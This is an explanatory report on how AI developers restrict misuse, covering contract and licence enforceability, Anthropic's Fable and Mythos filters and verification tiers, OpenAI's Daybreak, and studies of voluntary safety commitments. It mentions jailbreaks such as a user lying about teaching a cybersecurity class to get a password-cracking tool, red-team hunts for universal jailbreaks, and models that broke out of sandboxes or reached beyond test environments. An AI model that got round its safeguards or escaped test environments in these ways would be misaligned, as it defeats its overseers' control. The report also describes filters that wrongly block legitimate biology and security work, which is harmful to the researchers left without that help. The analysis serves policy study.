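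American courts disagree about when copyright law prevents a company from enforcing its terms of use. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit enforced the terms that came with software, because a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. In 2022 the Second Circuit ruled against Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, which had sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that it was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. In 2024 a federal judge in California used similar reasoning against X Corp., the owner of the former Twitter, which had sued a company for collecting and selling public posts.

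Bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor closely resemble the claim that Genius lost. Henderson and Lemley expect these bans to be the first that courts refuse to enforce, and would not regret this, since the developers trained their own models on other people's work. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance. A rule against impersonating real people, for example, concerns deception and privacy rather than copying, so a court could find it different enough from copyright to survive. But developers have more to gain from suing a competitor than from suing someone who has harassed a stranger.

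Other laws offer developers little help. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, once seemed to cover people who broke a website's terms. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that someone with lawful access to a system does not break this law just by misusing it. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a user who is refused a password-cracking tool, then gets one by telling the model that it is teaching a class on cybersecurity. They doubt that this counts as hacking the model. Using the tool to break into a hospital's computers could be a crime under the Act, but it would be one whether or not AI had helped.

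A developer that won a lawsuit for breach of its licence might not gain much. If the hospital's intruder had accepted the Llama licence before using the model to look for flaws, Meta could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to prove that it had lost any money. The hospital had lost a lot of money, but it had no contract with the intruder. Henderson and Lemley consider it unclear what remedy a developer could expect.

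In late 2024, they knew of no developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its rules on responsible use, though there had been obvious opportunities. People were using adapted image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued the owners of websites that offered this. Developers may have worried that winning would hurt them. If a court enforced website terms strictly, other websites could use the precedent against the developers' own data collection. Cost hardly explains their restraint, since some are among the largest companies in the world. Meta did try copyright after outsiders posted its LLaMA weights in 2023. It sent takedown notices to people hosting copies, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

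This is a prediction about American law, and Henderson and Lemley admit that some clauses might hold, especially against a user who clearly agreed to them in a part of the country where courts follow *ProCD*. They advise lawmakers to write prohibitions into statutes, which courts can enforce against anyone. California, by contrast, has in effect left part of the enforcement of its AI Transparency Act to a kind of contract that may not stand up in court. The Act makes developers of generative AI systems put hidden labels in what their systems produce. A developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to preserve the labels, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the labelling.

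The First Amendment prevents American legislators from banning much hate speech and disinformation, but a private company can forbid both in its terms. Some people will see this as a reason to make the terms enforceable, while others will object that a few companies are deciding what the public may say with a tool it increasingly depends on.

### What the terms do to users

Whether or not the terms stop misuse, they help protect developers from losses caused by their customers. Newman and Sawicki found that 75 of the 86 products they studied required users to indemnify the provider, meaning that the user must cover the provider's losses if a third party brings a claim against it. In 64 of the 75, breaking the terms was enough to trigger this duty. A use restriction can therefore make the customer pay for an accident instead of the company, even if the company never tries to stop the prohibited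 use.

The terms mostly protect the provider. Only two of the products promised to indemnify users against copyright claims over what the AI produced. Seventy-three had clauses that tried to rule out negligence claims against the provider, and 72 limited the damages a user could win, in one case to $50. Courts may not enforce all of these terms, but they may still discourage users who read them from pursuing a claim. The study left out products whose makers rely heavily on private contracts with businesses, so a hospital or a bank might get better terms by negotiating.

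Klyman also sees a fairness problem here. It may be reasonable to hold someone responsible for using a model to spread material that encourages self-harm. But the same rule makes little sense for a person in distress who asks the model for help with self-harm, and the developer is much better placed to prevent a bad answer.

Few individuals will know what they have agreed to. Newman and Sawicki cite a large study of internet users in which 0.2 per cent clicked through to a site's terms. Companies with legal departments are more careful, and Klyman expects most of them to comply to avoid legal risk. The list of prohibited uses therefore probably has the most influence on businesses that were already unlikely to commit serious crimes, such as attacking a hospital. It can still keep a respectable company out of profitable but harmful work.

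### Use restrictions in open model licences

By the usual definition, an open-source licence must let people use the software for any purpose. Some developers of open-weight models wanted to publish their work but keep some control over its use, so they adopted behavioural-use clauses, which are licence terms that forbid particular uses of a model. BigScience, for example, released its language model BLOOM under one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), a family that includes OpenRAIL. Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma.

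*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) treats these company licences as a separate group, because they also restrict redistribution and commercial use. Some licences limit who may use a model, whatever the purpose. Alibaba's licence for Qwen-VL, for example, restricted companies with more than 100 million users.

About one in five open-weight models comes with a use restriction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the top 500 and found that 17.8 per cent had custom licences with a use policy and another 3.4 per cent were Gemma models, which have a separate use policy. Permissive open-source licences, which allow almost anything, covered 61.4 per cent. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found a similar share when they sorted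 the licences of some 605,000 models, putting 19 per cent in the category for AI-specific licences with use restrictions.

These clauses are supposed to be passed on with the model. Anyone who shares Gemma, or a model derived from it, must give the recipient a copy of Google's agreement. Jewitt and colleagues studied whether such terms are passed on in practice by tracing popular models from Hugging Face into applications that programmers had shared on GitHub. They searched for the models' names and then analysed the code to confirm that it ran the models and didn't just mention them in a comment. This left about 136,000 repositories (folders of code for a project) that used nearly 7,000 models.

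Applications rarely kept the restrictions in the licences of the models they used. When a model had an AI-specific licence with use restrictions, the application's repository had a licence of the same kind only 0.4 per cent of the time. Terms that forbade commercial use were kept 6.7 per cent of the time. Across all types of licence, 35.5 per cent of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

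Programmers can license their own code as they like while the model it calls remains under its original terms, so the 0.4 per cent does not mean that nearly everyone broke the law. But Jewitt and colleagues point out that AI-specific licences commonly require an application to include those original terms, whatever licence covers its own code. When a programmer leaves them out, the next person to copy the project has no sign that any use is forbidden. The team's prototype tool could suggest a compatible licence in 86.4 per cent of cases, so most of the conflicts were avoidable, and many programmers may not have known or cared what the model's licence required.

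Restrictions also disappear when people turn one model into another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, compared models with the ones they were derived from. Licences tended to change from commercial terms to permissive ones, or to copyleft, which requires derived works to stay open. Model cards also got shorter with each generation, so their non-binding warnings may have been lost too.

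Use restrictions are even harder to enforce when a model is reposted without its licence. A contract binds only the parties to it, so someone who downloads the reposted model has not agreed to any restrictions. If the weights are not protected by copyright either, the original developer has no claim against that person. Klyman also cites the criticism that the Responsible AI Licenses do not require people who pass a model on to enforce the restrictions against recipients, and that the developer cannot sue those recipients itself. A restriction can therefore become unenforceable after the model is copied once, even if everyone involved is honest.

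### Once the weights are public

A use restriction on a public model depends largely on users choosing to comply. Klyman thinks such restrictions still have some value, because most people do not want to generate forbidden content and may follow a clear rule even if nobody enforces it. Someone who runs the model on a private computer to break into a system will ignore the restriction, and the law punishes the break-in regardless of what the licence says.

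Many people, however, use open-weight models through a company's product instead of running them on their own. The company hosting the model can enforce its own list of forbidden uses, whether or not the original developer asked it to. Publishing the weights therefore passes control over these people's use to whoever offers the model as a service, and that host may choose not to exercise it. A few developers have tried to keep control of hosting for themselves. The licence for Falcon 180B, for example, forbade users to host the model for others through a programming interface.

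Some American companies build their products on Chinese open-weight models. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive said that the company used Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The American government has little power over a developer in China, so to restrict how Americans use such a model, it would have to regulate the companies that use it.

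## Vetting users, filtering requests and monitoring use

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce a use restriction through the software or through how it grants access. Shevlane calls these software-level and procedural use controls. In his example, a developer doesn't want its language model used for medical diagnosis. It could remove medical text from the training data, so that the model learns little about disease. Or it could train the model as usual, ask users what they want it for, and turn away anyone who wants to diagnose patients.

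A model without medical knowledge is less useful to a nursing student, and vetting depends on people being honest about their plans. Developers therefore tend to limit both what a model can do and who can use it. For instance, Google's image-recognition service could recognise the faces of only a particular set of celebrities, and Google also limited which customers could use that feature.

### One request, from login to suspension

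Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released to the public in November 2026, to find exploitable flaws in hospital software. Anthropic knows little about the owner of an ordinary account. Users who need more freedom for security work can apply for verification, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Individuals must show a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. These checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but Anthropic can't use them to learn what someone with a genuine passport intends to do.

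The model may refuse a request, but it can base that decision only on the conversation and any files it has processed. It can easily refuse a user who writes that they want to hold a hospital to ransom, but when a user describes an authorised test, it has little evidence of whether the description is true.

Automatic filters also check the request. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for forbidden content in both users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic built one for biology by writing rules that separate allowed from blocked content, creating training examples based on those rules, and training the classifier on them, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Checking answers as well as requests helps when a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous answer.

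The filter might stop the hospital request, depending on its details. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable has been allowed to look for vulnerabilities since version 5.1, but its filters still block three related tasks: penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), and scanning compiled programs for flaws. A hospital often has only the compiled program, while a software supplier can give Fable the source code, so the filter might block the hospital's request and allow the supplier's.

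When a filter blocks a cybersecurity request to Fable, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When this happens, Anthropic tells the user. The substitution makes the filter's mistakes less disruptive, since users who are wrongly blocked still get an answer.

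Some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests, so the developer also needs records. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It promised to log every time an employee looked at the data, and not to train models on it. After some customers objected, Anthropic designed a system in which customers keep the records on cloud servers they control and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. A bank could use this to catch a rogue employee, but it would be a weaker check on a company whose managers were behind the misuse. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no data retention.

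A human reviewer can read the whole conversation, look at the account's history and ask for proof that the hospital agreed to a test. Human review takes far longer than an automatic check, so a developer can use it for only a small fraction of requests. If the reviewer finds a violation, the developer can restrict or close the account. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw verified access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

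### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Misuse is rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 100,000 is misuse, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of misuse but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of all other requests. In ten million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 cases of misuse and flag about 50,000 innocent requests, more than 500 for each case it caught. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each flag would need almost 1,700 hours, most of a working year.

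The number of innocent requests a filter flags for each case of misuse it catches is *f*(1 − *p*) / *cp*, where *p* is the share of requests that are misuse, *c* is the share of misuse the filter catches, and *f* is the share of innocent requests it flags. Halving *f* halves this number, while raising *c* from 95 to 100 per cent lowers it by only 5 per cent.

A developer can reduce wrong flags by vetting the people who trigger most of them and exempting those who pass from the filter. Suppose that security professionals and scientists account for 80 per cent of the wrong flags, and the developer vets and exempts them all. Suppose also that 5 of the 100 cases of misuse come from people who pass the vetting, perhaps by using a colleague's account.

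Another option is to narrow what the filter covers, for example by letting everyone look for flaws but not write exploits. Suppose this removes 60 per cent of the wrong flags but puts 20 of every 100 cases of misuse outside the filter's scope. The table shows the results for 10 million requests, again using invented figures.

| Arrangement | Innocent requests flagged | Misuse caught, out of 100 cases | Innocent requests flagged per case caught |
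|---|---|---|---|
| Same filter for everyone | 50,000 | 95 | about 526 |
| Professionals vetted and exempted | 10,000 | 90 | about 111 |
| Filter narrowed | 20,000 | 76 | about 263 |
| Both changes | 4,000 | 72 | about 55 |

Both changes spare many innocent users but let more misuse through. Together, they cause the developer to miss 28 cases instead of 5. Five of the 28 come from vetted users and may be the most serious, since those users face no filter.

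Vetted users would gain little from being vetted if the full filter still applied to them as an extra precaution. If misuse were ten times rarer among them, the filter would flag more than 5,000 of their innocent requests for each case of misuse it caught.

The harm from wrong flags also depends on the penalty. Closing the accounts behind 50,000 innocent requests would do far more harm than sending those requests to an older model. A developer could suspend only accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly, but wrong flags don't fall at random. If they did, an innocent user would trigger two in a row only once in 40,000 pairs of requests. A professional penetration tester, however, might trigger the filter all day and would look much like an attacker.

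### What broad filters cost biologists

A broad filter can block a lot of legitimate work. At launch, Fable 5's biology filter blocked so much that it became a running joke, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Users reported that harmless requests triggered the filter, and some sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic set Fable's filter to block even some questions that were very likely harmless, because its tests indicated that Fable could give someone making a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. It also argues that good and bad biology can look alike. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the parts of a snake's venom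 that make blood pressure crash.

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules and retrained it, with advice from internal and external experts. People could then ask Fable about their symptoms or lab results with far fewer interruptions, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It offered plans to academic scientists but limited those in biology and chemistry to its Opus models.

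Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals use Claude Mythos with looser biology filters. This helps those who are admitted, but a biologist must now pass a company's checks before using the best model for ordinary research.

### Project Glasswing and the split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first handled the problem in cybersecurity by withholding a model from the public. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

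Partners could use the model to find flaws in their own and open-source software and to run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It ran the programme itself, but suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to running large security projects of this kind.

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, after discussions with partners, the security industry and the American government, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

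Later that month, Anthropic replaced this all-or-nothing arrangement with two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which had no cybersecurity filters. More than 95 per cent of Fable sessions triggered no filters, and Anthropic considered Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as that of Mythos. Anthropic has kept this arrangement through two upgrades. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is still available to everyone and Mythos is offered to organisations that apply.

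One model can serve both groups because most of the restrictions are separate from it. Anthropic can change a customer's filters and offer several levels of access without training another model. In October 2026 it opened applications for three levels of cybersecurity access and moved Glasswing members to the highest level.

### Who can apply, and for what

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Approved users get what OpenAI calls "reduced refusals" on certain models, though some safeguards remain. The table compares the levels that the two companies offer.

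| Level of access | Who can apply | Main permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming that suspected flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, to test them |
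| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adult individuals | Reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved businesses | Advanced security assessments and controlled research on vulnerabilities |

Anthropic and OpenAI offer individuals different access. All three of Anthropic's levels include its strongest model, Mythos 5.2, with filters that depend on the level, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use it. At OpenAI, the same researcher could join Daybreak Blue and get fewer refusals from older models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. But Blue doesn't change the safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. Even Red members need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the newest of OpenAI's specialized cybersecurity models.

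Higher levels require more evidence. A penetration-testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a reference or similar proof of recent work. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Every applicant at this level must also confirm that it meets security requirements such as background checks. These requirements should make it harder for outsiders to take over an approved account.

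These requirements favour established organisations. A skilled self-taught hacker can get Defense Access, but not permission to write exploits. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

The rules vary widely depending on who might send the hospital request. Epic, the medical records company, would be testing its own product. Every level of Anthropic's programme allows this, but Epic would need Red Team Access to write exploits. A security firm working for a hospital needs separate approval from Anthropic to serve customers. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff use Claude and give the hospital only finished work that they have checked. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use. It directs firms that want to build services for customers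 to a partner programme and reviews each application.

Anthropic bans extortion and the mass destruction of data at every level, as well as any request with stated malicious intent. An intruder could get around the last rule by lying, so Anthropic has to rely on vetting and monitoring to catch those who do.

The developers make nearly all these decisions. Anthropic assesses applications for Specialized Access together with the American government, which also influenced who could use earlier versions of Mythos. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely. That last factor makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it favours a large software company over a small hospital.

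Small organisations might not be able to afford access even if the rules allow it. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access, training and other support over six months. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites applications from critical infrastructure organisations, non-profits and open-source maintainers, but does not guarantee applicants funding or access.

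### How well the filters work

Developers publish some measurements of their filters. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested it on a set of hacking tasks with the filters on and nobody trying to get around them. The model made no progress on any task. In a separate test, an outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using publicly known methods of evading safeguards, and Fable complied with none. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

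After the American government's export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, the company added another filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocked, in more than 99 per cent of cases, the technique that had prompted the controls. This is a good result against one known technique, but it gives little evidence of how well the filter would block techniques that nobody has reported.

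Wrong refusals are harder to measure because someone has to decide which refusals were wrong. Anthropic's early figure, that filters intervened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, includes both justified and unjustified blocks. If misuse is as rare as in the invented example, nearly all of those blocks affected innocent people. Because a session can contain many requests, the figure is not directly comparable with that example's 0.5 per cent.

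Anthropic later reported about 85 per cent fewer biology blocks after its August update and about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity blocks per session for programmers using Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55 per cent fewer blocks overall than 5.1, with about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

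Anthropic describes the change in cybersecurity as a reduction in false positives, but attributes some of it to a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. Some requests that the old filter correctly blocked are therefore now allowed. The new rule may well be better, but it does not show that the filter got better at telling defenders from attackers. Outsiders could judge that only if they knew how many innocent requests each filter blocks, and how much misuse each misses, under the same rules.

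Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Security professionals told CyberScoop in *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* that guardrails hindered their defensive work but did not meaningfully prevent it. One objected that an OpenAI tool would scan files on his own machine but not code stored on GitHub, where many programmers keep it. Such complaints give AI developers a commercial reason to loosen their filters, because most of the people the filters protect are not paying customers.

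Filters also use computing power, because a second AI system, the classifier, has to read the requests and answers. A smaller classifier uses less, but may be worse at distinguishing a vaccine researcher from someone making a weapon.

### What reports of banned accounts can show

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe accounts they have banned and what the owners were doing. These reports can establish that a kind of misuse happens. Anthropic, for example, has reported large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, and says that such operations often use thousands of fake accounts. Other developers can look for the same pattern, and the use of fake accounts is a reason not to rely on identity checks at sign-up alone.

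Developers' reports on the misuse they catch are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is. A developer can ban only the accounts it notices, and it chooses which cases to publish. A company that caught 95 of 100 attackers and one that caught 95 of 1,000 could publish identical reports. If bans doubled the next year, misuse might have increased, or the company might have hired more investigators.

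The cases that developers detect are also unlikely to be typical, because careless attackers, such as the medical-imaging hackers who left their control panel unprotected, are easier to detect. Independent auditors could get closer to the true rate by reviewing a random sample of requests that no filter had flagged, though at 1 case in 100,000 the sample would have to be very large.

### Whether Mythos was dangerous enough to restrict

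Vetting and filtering are worthwhile only if the model gives attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. Sceptics suspected Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's abilities. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

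The evidence on exploiting flaws was strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure this skill, into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

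It was harder to tell how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262 per cent above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found just one minor vulnerability, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

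Epoch AI thought Mythos's main advantages in this work were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious. These advantages could still save defenders a lot of time. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, and that a wide release would probably have forced defenders to patch software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

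Epoch AI's findings support restricting exploits more strongly than restricting searches for flaws. Anthropic later took a similar approach with Fable 5.1, letting it look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. More recent results suggest a moderate gap between models in finding flaws. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3 per cent, Pogorelec reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that Mythos 5.2 discovered flaws at roughly twice the rate of Mythos 5.1.

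Even a justified restriction may not stay useful for long. CyberScoop cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute that open-source and foreign models are four to seven months behind the leading American ones. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, doubted that such a short delay for adversaries was worth the burden on law-abiding defenders. His objection is strongest when filters block the defenders too. But if trusted partners can use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers catch up, a few months could be valuable.

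## How far developers can be relied on to regulate themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI write, apply and enforce most of their own rules on who may use their strongest models. American governments of both parties have relied on this kind of self-regulation. The Biden administration asked companies for voluntary commitments in 2023. In September 2026 President Trump persuaded six companies to sign a safety accord he called "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

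### What developers have that regulators lack

Part of the reason is that few people know how to train a frontier model or test what it can do, and many of them work for the companies a regulator would supervise. Even the private regulators that Ball (2025) proposes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would probably have to recruit from the industry.

Developers can also change their rules quickly. Anthropic rewrote Fable 5's biology filter within about two months of the model's launch. Britain's Labour government, by contrast, had not passed its promised rules a year after its election. Ball adds that developers adjust their models' weights almost every week, so an official who approved one version would soon face another.

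Access matters most for use restrictions, because a company hosting a model can read requests as they arrive and a regulator normally can't. Ball lists several jobs for which only the developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security weaknesses, hardening the model against jailbreaks and watching for illicit requests. So even under a strict law, the developer's staff would run the filter that determines whether the model answers a request about hospital software.

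*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and use the same method in several countries. But a company that breaks a voluntary commitment faces no penalty. It can sign and do nothing, or do part of the work in a way nobody can check, while the public believes it has acted.

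### Why competition loosens restrictions

Suppose two developers, A and B, sell similar models, and both block requests to write exploits. The filters annoy many honest customers. If one firm loosens its filter, it will win some of the other's customers. The table shows each firm's yearly profit in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | B keeps its restrictions | B loosens them |
|---|---|---|
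| A keeps its restrictions | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A loosens them | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps its restrictions, A can raise its profit from 10 to 14 by loosening its own. If B loosens, A can raise its profit from 4 to 7 by doing the same. A therefore loosens regardless of what it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept their restrictions, because neither has won customers from the other and both face more lawsuits and bad publicity.

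A large enough penalty changes this. With a fine of 5 for loosening, A would earn 9 by loosening alone, less than 10, and 2 by loosening alongside B, less than 4. Both firms would then keep their restrictions. The fine has to exceed 4, the most a firm can gain by loosening, and has to be larger if the regulator misses some violations. If the regulator catches half of them, the fine has to exceed 8.

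A shared rule would instead make the firms move together, so they would choose between earning 10 each and earning 7 each, and would easily choose 10. But each firm would still profit from cheating, so someone has to check that they all comply.

The firms might manage without a regulator if they expect to compete for many years. B could threaten to loosen its restrictions permanently as soon as A does. By loosening, A would then gain 4 in the first year and lose 3 every year after. If A values a dollar of next year's profit at δ dollars today, keeping the restrictions is more profitable when 3δ/(1 − δ) is greater than 4, which means δ is above 4/7 (about 0.57). An ordinary business would easily meet that condition, but a developer that expects the next model or two to decide who dominates the industry might not. The threat is also useless if B can't tell that A has changed its filter.

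Customers could also change the figures. If enough of them preferred the stricter company that loosening alone earned 9 instead of 14, neither firm would want to loosen its rules first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a similar effect from his strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". In it, a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the others.

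The table leaves out everyone who isn't a customer, such as the patients of a hospital under attack. If outsiders suffer most of the harm from misuse, each firm might earn 11 if both loosened their restrictions, and they would willingly agree on a weak rule.

### What companies did about their promises

The White House obtained eight commitments from seven companies in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights and report publicly on what their models could do.

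Wang and colleagues broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple scored 13. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe frontier development, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41. Some of the commitments made little sense for the lower-scoring group. For example, several of those companies got full marks for labelling image or audio output because they didn't make models that produce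 it.

Fifteen of the 16 companies publicly stated which uses of their models were inappropriate. Their average score for securing model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. A list of forbidden uses is easy to publish, but if someone steals the weights, the developer can no longer enforce it.

A zero in this study means that the team found no adequate public evidence that the company kept a commitment, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. On the other hand, the team gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them. The scores also can't show how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

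At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies that had already published frameworks and 13 more that had promised to do so before the next summit, in February 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found 12 frameworks to assess.

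One study scored AI companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8, with a median of 18. The standard was demanding, one of the researchers had helped to develop it, and AI companies have had far less practice at managing risk than airlines. But a company that copied the best existing answer on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so much of the gap was not due to a lack of scientific knowledge. The difference was largest in governance, which covers matters such as who may halt a project and who audits the people in charge.

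The wording of the frameworks was a bigger problem than their length. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". An outsider can't show that a company has broken a promise to consider something. Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company violating its own framework.

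Stelling and colleagues judged only what companies had promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which has the newest ratings, also covers what companies did. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 2026, including test results, published policies and companies' answers to a survey. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. No company got higher than a D+ for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI.

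| Study | What it scored | Highest | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that 16 companies kept their 2023 commitments | OpenAI, 83% | 50% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The content of 12 safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | The safety practices of nine companies | Anthropic, C+ | Z.ai, D- | Mistral, F |

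Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, objected to its grade. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that the index penalised open models, whose business users can add the safety controls they need. It also warned of the risk of a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral's concern about who holds control is reasonable, but the safeguards that businesses add for their own use don't prevent other users from removing a model's safeguards.

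The 2023 commitments had no way to monitor whether companies kept them, a weakness that the accord of September 2026 is meant to fix. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of all this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached beyond test environments.

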